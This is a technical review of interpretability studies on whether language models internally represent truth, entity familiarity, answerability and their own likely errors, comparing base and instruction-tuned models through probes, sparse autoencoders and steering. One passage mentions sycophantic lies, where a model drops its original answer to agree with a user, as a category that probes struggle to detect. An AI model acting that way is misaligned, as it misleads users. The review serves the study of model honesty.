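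### Applying base directions to tuned models

For the main test, they used six sets of statements. They computed the direction on five sets and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning the wording of one topic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages of statements classified correctly were:

| Test statements | Base direction, base model | Instruct direction, instruct model | Base direction, instruct model |
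|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

Averaged over the six sets, the base direction classified 93.2% of statements correctly in the instruct model, and the instruct model's own direction classified 92.7%. For Mistral, the averages were 89.0% and 87.2%. The base direction was computed only from the base model's states, before any fine-tuning, so pretraining must have produced it.

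Oddly, on cities, the direction from the base Llama scores 81.1% on the base model and 95.9% on the instruct version. Post-training might have separated true from false statements more cleanly along this existing direction. But the classifier, in the form the paper gives, has no adjustable constant, so its accuracy also depends on where the zero point falls, and a uniform shift in the hidden states could produce the same gain. AUROC would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports accuracy. In Mistral the scores are 93.8% and 95.8%, so the jump isn't a general effect of tuning.

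Du and colleagues also steered the models by adding t to the hidden states to push an answer towards "TRUE", or subtracting it to push towards "FALSE". They measured the effect as a fraction of the largest possible change. For example, if the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.8 on false statements and adding t raises it to 0.82, the difference has moved by 1.62 out of a possible 1.8, an effect of 0.90. On cities, the base direction had an effect of 0.90 in Llama's instruct version, compared with 0.88 for the instruct model's own direction. The gap between the two directions was at most 0.04 on any set of statements, and at most 0.02 in Mistral. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy because it shows that moving the state along this direction changes the answer. However, it only concerns verdicts on supplied statements, and doesn't show that the direction affects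 which facts a model states unprompted.

By contrast, the direction for refusing harmful requests differs between base and tuned models. The two have "entropy neurons", which adjust how concentrated a model's output probabilities are, but these neurons are too similar to explain the models' difference in confidence.

Laubrock partly replicated this work with six base models from other families. Probes trained separately on each version to tell true from false statements about diverse facts reached the equivalent of an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95 in the base models and between 0.88 and 0.95 after post-training. Probes that read the last token of the prompt usually lost accuracy in the upper layers when trained on one version and tested on the other. Du and colleagues read Llama's states at layer 12, so their finding that the direction survives post-training may not extend to the layers closest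 to the output.

### Negation and the objection of Levinstein and Herrmann

None of the six sets in Du's main test consists of negated statements. This matters because Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that earlier probes trained on plain statements failed on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. They also argued that probes could fail for a conceptual reason, because researchers can only label statements whose truth people have already settled. On such statements, a probe that picks out what most people accept may score just as well as one that picks out the truth.

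*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers a reply to the finding about negation. As *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) summarises it, truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction. In a simplified form, the part of the hidden state that depends on truth is

$$h = \tau\,(t_G + p\,t_P)$$

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The component $t_G$ indicates truth in both kinds of statement. The component $t_P$ changes sign under negation, so for statements about cities it indicates whether the city and the country belong together, whatever the sentence claims about them.

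A probe trained only on plain statements learns the sum $t_G + t_P$. On a negated statement, its score is

$$\tau\,(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\,\bigl(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\bigr)$$

It therefore misclassifies every negated statement if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves the general component, $t_G$.

Laubrock found this reversal in two base models. Probes trained on plain statements about cities scored the equivalent of an AUROC of 0.18 on negated statements in the OLMo 2 base model and 0.16 in the Apertus base model. Both scores are far below chance, so the probes mostly tracked whether the city and country belonged together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure gave 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 0.98 for Apertus. Fine-tuning substantially changed what a probe learns from plain statements in these two families,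 which limits the claim that post-training preserves the truth direction.

Probes that Laubrock trained directly on negated statements separated true from false perfectly in all six base models. This is limited evidence that the models represent truth, because when every statement in a set contains "not", a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't belong together. The probe could therefore read that association and reverse the sign. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models provide better evidence, since their own answers to negated statements were already perfect. Pretraining can evidently teach a model to combine a fact with a negation, although OLMo 3's pretraining includes some instruction data.

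Probes also fail to generalise in other ways. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as empirical facts, logical inferences and facts within fictional worlds. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked on the others, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data together worked on everything. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction may exist even when a probe fails to generalise, because the probe's training data may have been too narrow.

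Their comparison of base and chat models also suggests that post-training changes how models represent truth. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Steering along the general direction made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers slightly worse, so a probe may be able to read truth from a direction the model doesn't use to produce true answers.

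These replies mostly answer the empirical objection. The conceptual one remains, because even a richer set of labelled statements includes only those whose truth people have already settled. Du and colleagues call what they measure an "internal belief of truthfulness", but a representation need not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that imagining something also involves representing it, but only a belief is defective for being untrue. A base model has to continue novels and conspiracy theories as well as encyclopedias, so it could plausibly represent what is true according to a given document without holding any view of its own.

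### Detecting unsupported sentences in a supplied text

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden state indicates that a sentence doesn't follow from the text before it. They gave an "observer" model a news article followed by a summary sentence, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models had written both the faithful sentences and the ones with an invented detail, so the observer was processing another model's errors.

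GPT-2-small, a 2019 model without instruction tuning, reached an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.98 for Gemma-2-9B. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged sentences that are unsupported and the share of unsupported sentences that the probe flags.) This gap is weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning, because Gemma-2-9B is roughly 70 times as large and the paper doesn't state whether its Gemma checkpoints were pretrained or instruction-tuned. Their names lack the "it" suffix that Google gives tuned versions, which suggests but doesn't prove that they were only pretrained.

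GPT-2-small's probe scored an F1 of 0.78 on the news data, the same as a classifier that only measured the overlap in wording between the article and the sentence. If half the sentences are unsupported, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.67. The news results therefore provide no evidence that GPT-2-small, the only observer that certainly had no instruction tuning, encodes anything beyond word overlap.

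To make word overlap a less useful cue, O'Neill and colleagues had a model write 2,000 short stories with logically consistent or contradictory endings. In one contradictory story, Jack has been bald for ten years and goes to the barber for a haircut. Gemma-2-9B's probe scored about 0.75 on these stories, compared with 0.66 for word overlap. The researchers then trained the observer models to predict the text of 1,000 correct endings and no contradictory ones. With newly trained probes, the score rose to 0.89 for Gemma-2-9B and by 0.10 for GPT-2-small. This suggests that ordinary text prediction can strengthen the signal without training a model to behave as an assistant.

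But the probe seems to respond at least partly to how far new text departs from what came before it, rather than to whether the new text is supported. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of general text, the passages it rated least like hallucinations consistently contained repetition, often whole sentences copied word for word. Pushing Gemma-2-2B strongly away from the hallucination direction made 84% of its summaries repetitive.

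### From judging statements to predicting confabulation

In all the probe experiments on simple statements, the model only has to recognise a fact that is already in the text. When the model has to answer a question, researchers can't use a truth direction to assess the answer until the model has written it, which is too late to predict a confabulation.

High accuracy on familiar facts also reveals little about facts the model doesn't know. Suppose a model knows 90% of the facts in a test set. A probe that is right on all of these and guesses on the rest will score 95%, close to the result for cities in Llama's instruct version, even though it has no information about the unknown facts. Laubrock's results on diverse facts are consistent with this. The OLMo 2 base model's own verdicts had the equivalent of an AUROC of 0.90, while the probe reached 0.94. Laubrock interprets this to mean that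 the verdicts were limited mainly by what the model knew, and that the hidden state held little further information they could have used.

The false statements in these tests also differ from a model's own errors. Du and colleagues' examples include "The giraffe is a crustacean" and "Cacti store water in their ears", which a language model would rarely write unless asked to. When a model confabulates, it tends to write false statements to which it assigns high probability. If the truth direction partly tracks plausibility, as the negation results suggest for some base models, a probe based on it will tend to classify these errors as true. The probe could therefore do very well on the standard sets and still miss most confabulations.

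A truth direction could still help indirectly. If claims about unknown facts score near the boundary between true and false, such a score could be a sign of uncertainty. The better calibration that Liu and colleagues found in their probes gives some reason to expect this. Du's results can't show whether it happens, because accuracy counts a verdict at 51% the same as one at 99%. Testing it requires facts the model may not know, such as those about obscure people, and false statements drawn from the model's own wrong answers.

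## Signals for unknown entities and unanswerable questions

A truth direction can only assess an answer the model has already written. But if the hidden state encodes whether the model knows anything about a person or film, that signal is usually available before a confabulation begins, because the question usually includes the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 models and then used it to control refusals in the chat versions.

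### Finding features for known and unknown entities

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

The directions $d_j$ and the constant b are the same for every input, and only the weights $a_j(x)$, called activations, change. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of nonzero activations, so each state uses only a few directions. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent or feature, and can often tell what it stands for from the texts on which it is active.

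For this part of the work, Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2. Its developers trained the SAEs on the base models, using pretraining text without labels marking entities as known or unknown. Ferrando and colleagues used such labels only afterwards, to pick out relevant latents.

The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete sentences about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

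They then computed how often each latent was active at the last token of the name, separately for known and unknown entities. The difference between the two rates is the latent's separation score. For example, a latent active on 70% of unknown films and 5% of known ones would score 0.65 on films. They selected the latent whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, which excluded any latent that responded only to obscure songs. The best latents were in the middle layers.

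In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked latent for unknown entities activates on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while a different latent activates on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

The labels come from the model's own answers, so they reflect what the model knows better than a measure of fame would. But discarding the middle group makes the task easier and removes entities the model partly knows, about which it probably confabulates often.

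The researchers tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, with mixed results. The unknown latent was active for 53% of titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers repeated the work with another set of SAEs. The known latent was active for 6%, 22% and 13% respectively. The unknown latent was active more often than the known one in all three models, as it should be for new songs, but in the Gemma models it missed almost half of them. Some of these misses may not be errors, since a new song can share its title with an old one.

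Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the latents' activations on web text and the probability the model had given to each token (0.067 for the known latent in Gemma 2 2B). This is evidence against another explanation, that the latents only track how predictable a name is, as the tokens of a famous name are easier to predict from one another.

However, this latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens, which keeps any correlation small. If the latent were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens where it is active have probabilities almost 0.9 standard deviations above average, a large difference. The test is more convincing for the unknown latent, where the correlation was zero, though the researchers note that tokens that activate unknown latents tend to be somewhat less predictable.

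*Do I Know This Entity?* states in its preprint abstract that the directions suggest "that models might have self-knowledge". The conference version says instead that models "can have self-knowledge". The preprint's wording fits the evidence better, because the latents missed many unfamiliar songs.

### Steering the chat model's refusals

Google fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 partly on examples of refusing, to reduce hallucinations. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether latents from the base model affect these refusals. They steered the chat model by adding a latent's direction, scaled by a constant, to its hidden states at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused some without steering. Adding the unknown direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types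 of entity, and could make the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known direction reduced refusals slightly. In one case, it made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, which the model had refused to answer without steering.

The pushes were large, with α between 400 and 550, or about twice the length of the hidden state. Answers about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, show that the direction produces refusals only over a certain range of α. With no push, the model confidently gave his birthplace as Berlin. At 200 and 300 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find a player of that name. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and from 700 upwards many answers were garbled.

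The researchers also did the opposite of steering by changing the chat model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown direction. Refusals fell sharply.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned Llama already refused most questions about unknown entities, and steering with its known-entity latent didn't reduce these refusals.

### Whether fine-tuning reuses the base feature

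The Gemma Scope SAEs were not trained on the chat model's activations, yet one of their directions controls refusal, a behaviour that Google trained into the chat model. The simplest explanation is that pretraining produced a feature for unfamiliar names and fine-tuning connected refusal to it. Reusing this feature would be easier than learning to recognise unfamiliar names from scratch.

A base model may have such a feature because it helps determine whether the model retrieves a fact or guesses from context, which would improve its predictions. When Gemma 2 completes a sentence about an entity, early layers gather information about the entity at the last token of its name. Attention heads in later layers, which move information between tokens, then copy the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown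 ones. Pushing along the unknown direction reduced this attention, and pushing along the known direction increased it.

The top unknown latent reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random latents in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten.

Steering alone is fairly weak evidence that the chat model normally uses this feature to refuse. Kazei found three directions in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, 50 to 81 degrees apart, and steering along any of them made most would-be confabulations begin like refusals. Only about a third of these became full refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without editing the hidden state, produced full refusals at the same rate. So a direction can trigger refusals just by making a certain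 opening likely, whether or not it carries information about what the model knows.

Removing the unknown direction, as Ferrando and colleagues did, gives better evidence than steering because it doesn't push the model into an unusual state. But they removed it from every layer and every token, which could disrupt refusals in other ways. They report random latents as a control for steering, and removing random directions from the weights would be a useful control for this experiment.

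Proving reuse would require comparing checkpoints from the base model to the chat model. If fine-tuning reuses the feature, the latent should respond to the same names at every checkpoint, while its effect on the probability of a refusal grows. Changes of a natural size, such as replacing the activation for an unknown player with the one for a known player, should also be enough to change the answer.

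Removing the feature from the base model before fine-tuning it to refuse would be a more direct test. If the model then learns more slowly or generalises worse to new names than a copy with a random direction removed, fine-tuning normally depends on the feature. Fine-tuning might also rebuild the feature, which would suggest that it can create the signal as well as reuse it.

### The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

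Researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model. Kazei describes this work as confirming the finding in Gemma. The researchers approximated part of the network with features similar to SAE latents, then graphed how these features raise or lower one another's activation as the model produces a particular output token.

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a sports figure of that name. In the graph, this reply comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a human and an assistant switch this group on, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further, and these also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

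When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it produce words like "Hypothetical".

Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. This seems to differ from Ferrando's result, in which the corresponding intervention made Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. The Gemma refusal is a single example, though, because Ferrando and colleagues measured the refusal rate of almost 100% on unknown entities. The interventions in Haiku also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and the researchers who ran them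 concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

This circuit can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. The familiar name was apparently enough to prevent a refusal. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, Haiku refused. It also refused, without any intervention, when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

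The Anthropic researchers attribute the refusals to fine-tuning and the guessing to pretraining, based on two observations of the fine-tuned model. Haiku continued the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", and its "can't answer" features get direct input from features for the conversation format. Without that format, the model behaves more like a base model, but it still has its fine-tuned weights. The results therefore show that refusal depends on the format, and fine-tuning is the obvious explanation, but they don't show which features existed before fine-tuning. The evidence from Gemma is stronger on this point because its SAEs were trained on the base model.

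### A familiar name with a missing fact

Consider the question of which hospital Michael Jordan was born in. The answer is Cumberland Hospital in Brooklyn, but a small model could easily name one in North Carolina, where he grew up. The following table compares this with other questions one might ask such a model:

| Question | Familiar entity? | Answerable? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport did Michael Jordan play? | Yes | Yes | Correct answer |
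| Which hospital was Michael Jordan born in? | Yes | Yes | Confabulation |
| Where was the player Leo Barnhorst born? | No | Yes | Confabulation or refusal |
| Where was the made-up player Wilson Brown born? | No | No | Confabulation or refusal |
| Who will win the NBA title in 2050? | Yes | No | Guess or refusal |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar entities would not flag the question about the hospital, and neither would a perfect detector of unanswerable questions. Only a signal about the particular fact could reveal the error. Entity features would still catch many confabulations, because models make many errors about unfamiliar people. But a test set made up of very famous and very obscure entities would exaggerate how well these features work.

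Refusals can miss these cases too. Kazei's benchmark includes 153 obscure questions whose answers were probably in the training data. Qwen3-1.7B got about two-thirds of them wrong and refused none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after the training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions name a year. The model seems to have learned to refuse when a question mentions a recent date, which is much easier than recognising a gap in its knowledge.

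Ferrando and colleagues also searched for latents that directly distinguish correct from wrong answers, excluding questions the model refused. In Gemma 2B IT, an instruction-tuned model from the previous generation, the best latent, read just before the answer began, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent is active on statements about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". This signal is closer to the model's likelihood of confabulating than entity recognition is. But the researchers found it in a chat model, using an SAE made for that model, so it is only weak evidence about the base version.

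### Detecting unanswerable questions

Work on answerability began with questions about a supplied passage. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. This tests whether a model can compare a question with a text, and doesn't require it to know what it has memorised. All three of their models, Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, were instruction-tuned.

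Linear probes trained on 800 examples per dataset, reading the last layer at the first generated token, reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.90 with an ordinary prompt. Baseline probes on the network's input embeddings, which carry no context, scored below 0.50.

That baseline is too easy to beat. Flagging every question as unanswerable would score 0.67 on SQuAD, where half the test questions are unanswerable, and 0.82 on Natural Questions, where 69% are. The probes clearly improved on this for SQuAD, scoring 0.83 to 0.90, but scored only 0.86 to 0.87 on Natural Questions. There is some evidence that the models also use this information. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased the linear signal from Flan-UL2's first-token state on SQuAD, the F1 score of the model's own abstentions fell from 0.50 to 0.31.

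Later work tested whether such signals transfer to new datasets. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), a single direction transferred between datasets more reliably than a trained classifier did, especially after its threshold was slightly adjusted. Steering along that direction also changed how often the models abstained. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) contrasts the transfer of answerability probes across reading-comprehension datasets with a 2025 finding by Orgad and colleagues that error detectors didn't transfer universally across ten tasks. The success of answerability probes should therefore be treated cautiously as evidence that models can predict their own errors.

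In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured answerability and correctness on the same questions in five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from the SelfAware benchmark, which mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no known answer. Probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

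Wagner then scored the answerable questions that the models got wrong on the same scale. In Gemma 2 2B, the average answerability score was 0.90 for questions answered correctly, 0.86 for answerable questions answered wrongly and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. On average, the probe scored the model's confabulations about ordinary facts almost the same as its correct answers.

This could be an artefact of the training labels, which put all answerable questions in one class, whether the model answered them correctly or not. So Wagner trained new probes without the wrongly answered questions. The new probes still placed these questions much closer to the correctly answered ones than to the unanswerable ones, and separated wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. An answerability signal is therefore a poor predictor of the model's own errors, even when it identifies unanswerable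 questions almost perfectly.

The SelfAware result is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that saw only the words of the questions scored 0.87. On CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption, a words-only classifier scored 0.59 and probes on the hidden state scored 0.69 to 0.73. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE. The models seem to have a moderate signal that goes beyond wording and carries over to another kind of faulty question.

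### Encoding answerability without abstaining

A 2026 experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B compared the model's internal signal of answerability with its behaviour on all 3,369 SelfAware questions. By layer 15 of 32, a linear probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

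The model also abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27%), a slightly higher rate than for the unanswerable ones, so its abstentions hardly tracked answerability. Some of the abstentions on answerable questions may still have been appropriate, if the model didn't know the answer. Among the unanswerable questions, the ones it abstained on were on average slightly closer to the answerable side than the ones it answered, so a stronger signal of unanswerability didn't make abstention more likely.

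These figures probably overstate how often a model confabulates despite encoding that a question is unanswerable. Wagner's results suggest that much of the probe's accuracy may come from the wording of the questions. Many of the unanswerable questions are subjective or hypothetical, and the experiment wrongly counts a reasonable discussion of one as a confabulation. A model with only 3 billion parameters graded the responses, and the check against human judgment covered just 15 of them.

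The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. Slobodkin and colleagues added a hint that a question might be unanswerable and told the model what to reply in that case. On Natural Questions, the F1 score of Flan-T5-xxl's abstentions rose from 0.06 to 0.86, while the probes' scores hardly changed. Most of the gap in that model therefore came from the original prompt, which didn't mention that a question might be unanswerable. The hint also lowered the models' F1 scores on answerable questions by 8% on average.

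Prompting works less well when the signal is weaker. When Wagner told a model to check the assumptions behind each CREPE question, it challenged sound assumptions as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. When he gave this instruction only for questions that a hidden-state probe had flagged, the precision of the challenges tripled. The model's hidden states contained information about which assumptions were false, but the model didn't use it well, even when told to check them.

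Steering can make a model abstain more, but it seems to help least with confident errors. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), three models answered 4,000 questions from PopQA, a benchmark about entities of varying popularity. Steering along an "unknown" direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for a random direction. It turned far fewer confident errors into abstentions. If those confident errors include wrong answers about famous people, such as the one about the hospital where Jordan was born, connecting the signal better to the model's behaviour wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

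None of the three studies with identified checkpoints (Slobodkin, Wagner and the Llama experiment) included a base model, so they can't show whether pretraining or fine-tuning produced the answerability signal. Repeating the Llama experiment on the base version would be easy, but a high score on SelfAware would prove little because the wording of the questions largely reveals whether they are answerable. CREPE would be a better test because a base model's probe would have to beat a baseline of 0.59, compared with 0.87 on SelfAware.

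## Predicting the model's own errors: base and instruction-tuned models compared

Signals for unfamiliar names and unanswerable questions miss many errors, so a more direct test is to train a probe to predict whether the model's own answer is wrong. Yeom and colleagues did this for base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They concluded that instruction tuning moves information about correctness to before the answer begins. Their detailed scores show a smaller difference than the one they report, and much of it may come from differences in when each model starts to answer.

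### Probes on Qwen and Llama before the answer

The researchers tested Qwen3.5 in four sizes (0.8 to 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 in three (1 to 8 billion), each in a base and an instruct version. For the probes, the models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The researchers recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt and trained a linear probe on it to predict whether the model would select a wrong option.

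Yeom and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.87 for the instruct models and 0.50 to 0.63 for the Llama base models. They also report that the instruct versions of Qwen beat the base versions at all four sizes, by 0.08 on average. The scores that the paper lists for each Qwen model don't reproduce this:

| Qwen3.5 size | Base, before generation | Instruct, before generation | Base, after one token | Instruct, after one token |
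|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.602 | 0.637 | 0.610 | 0.626 |
| 2B | 0.691 | 0.716 | 0.771 | 0.730 |
| 4B | 0.750 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.819 |
| 9B | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.747 | 0.752 | 0.751 |

Before generation, the instruct models' AUROC is only 0.025 higher on average, and at 9 billion parameters the base model's is slightly higher. With 1,000 questions, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of at least 0.015, so most of the individual differences are small enough to be sampling noise.

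The gap is larger in other layers. The instruct models lead by an average of 0.12 in the middle layer and 0.09 in the second-to-last. Their lead is about 0.05 when we compare each model's best score from the four layers listed.

The scores near chance are specific to Llama, and the paper doesn't break them down by model. The Qwen base models score between 0.60 and 0.84, and the top score is high for a model that has had no instruction tuning and hasn't written anything yet. But the paper has no baseline that uses only the question's text, so the probe may partly be detecting hard questions.

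### What the base models were about to write

Yeom and colleagues define the commitment step as the token at which a model begins its answer. On short factual questions, the instruct models usually began with the answer. Given the same prompt, the base models tended to write a blank line first. The 2B and 4B base models gave the blank line a probability of 93 to 99%, while the 0.8B model gave it 24 to 84% and the 9B model gave it 45 to 66%.

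Even in a tuned model, a measurement taken slightly too early can miss a signal of whether the answer will be right. The researchers asked the 9B instruct model to answer 500 questions in full sentences, so it often reached the answer only after some introductory words. At each token, they measured the total probability of the tokens that could begin the correct answer. At the commitment step, this probability was most predictive of whether the answer would be right. It was no better than chance two or more tokens earlier, and it was back at chance a few tokens later. The measure isn't a probe, since it uses the answer key and concerns output probabilities.

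Output format could still fully explain the gap between base and instruct probes, although the paper argues that it can't because the gap appears at nearly every layer, including the first. A model about to answer must have retrieved a candidate answer by the end of the prompt, whereas a model about to write a blank line can do this later. Ferrando and colleagues found that attention heads in Gemma 2 copy a fact to the end of the prompt in the later part of the network, but well before the output layer. A difference in timing should therefore also appear in the middle layers, where the gap is largest.

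Noisy labels might explain a gap in the first layer, which timing wouldn't. If a base model sometimes picks a wrong option because it mishandles the layout, its errors depend partly on accidents that no probe could predict. Suppose 20% of its labels are effectively random. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then score only 0.74, and probes at every other layer would also lose a fifth of their lead over chance. On short factual questions, format clearly hurt the Qwen base models. The 9B base model got 3.0% right, compared with 29.4% for its instruct version and 13.1% for the much smaller Llama 1B base model. The paper doesn't show how much format affected the multiple-choice questions used for the probes.

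The scores after one generated token are the best available evidence on timing. The base models gained 0.030 on average from that token and the instruct models 0.005, which closed the gap in the last layer. Nearly all of the base models' gain came from the 2B and 4B models, which gained 0.080 and 0.034, while the other two gained 0.008 and −0.001. The 2B and 4B models were also the two that were almost certain to write a blank line on the factual questions, which would be expected if the blank line was delaying the signal. However, there are only four models, and the blank-line probabilities come from a different kind of question. The paper lists these scores only for the last layer, so the larger gap in the middle layers might remain.

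Two controls would settle most of this. The first is to give both versions the same few-shot prompt, with enough solved examples that both answer at the first token. The second is to let each model write any filler it produces before answering, and train the probe on the state just before the answer. It would also help to make the instruct model write a blank line first. If its probe score at the end of the prompt then fell to the base model's level, timing would explain the gap.

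### The gap in output probabilities

Yeom and colleagues found a much larger AUROC gap between instruct and base models, 0.29 on average, when they used the probability of the correct option to predict whether the model would choose it. The instruct models scored 0.974 to 0.999 and the base models 0.558 to 0.748. The researchers take this to mean that instruction tuning greatly improves how information in the hidden state reaches the output.

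But the way the measure is defined almost guarantees high instruct scores. Suppose a model divides all its probability among four letters and answers with the most probable one. It must be right if the correct letter has more than 0.5 and wrong if that letter has less than 0.25, so only values in between leave any doubt. The measure also requires the answer key, so it can't show whether a model has any information about its own errors.

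A base model can score badly on this measure because its letter probabilities don't reflect its answer. Suppose that on one question the four letters share only 3% of the probability, with 2% on the correct letter, and the other 97% goes to a blank line. On another question the letters share 60%, with 10% on the correct letter and 40% on a wrong one. If the grader takes the most probable letter, the model is right on the first question and wrong on the second, yet the correct letter has a higher probability on the second. Dividing each letter's probability by the four letters' total would fix the ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found base models well calibrated on MMLU letters, so letter probabilities can reflect a base model's answer when the prompt suits the model.

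A fairer measure is the probability a model gives to the answer it writes, since this doesn't use the answer key. The paper reports this measure for short factual questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.812 in the base version and 0.740 in the instruct version. The base version does better in all four Llama pairs and in Qwen2.5-72B, with an average of 0.774 compared with 0.735. The smaller Qwen base models are exceptions, scoring between 0.30 and 0.52. They got at most 3% of the questions right, and the probability of a blank line is a poor indicator of whether the answer after it is right.

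Hidden states may add little to a good error detector built from a model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the signals available from the output into one detector, then added hidden states. Adding them raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. This suggests that much of what an own-error probe finds is already in the output probabilities, at least for open-ended answers.

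### Sharper wrong answers after tuning

To study the commitment step, Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model assigns a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St", 0.131 to "C", and 0.501 to all accepted first tokens combined. But the most probable single token is "Mos", at 0.312, which begins a different answer, so the model writes that answer.

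They call an error a commitment failure if the right answer has a total probability of at least 0.2. In the instruct models, commitment failures made up 16% of errors at the smallest sizes and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. The paper's title describes such models as "knowing the answer", which is often too generous, because in about 80% of commitment failures the first token is acceptable and the continuation is wrong, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" covers everyone called Adam, so it is weak evidence that the model was close to answering "Adam Smith".

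In the remaining failures, the first token is wrong. The average probability of this wrong token rises with model size in the instruct models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In the base models it stays near 0.30 at every size. The paper calls this increase sharpening and attributes it to instruction tuning because size alone doesn't produce it.

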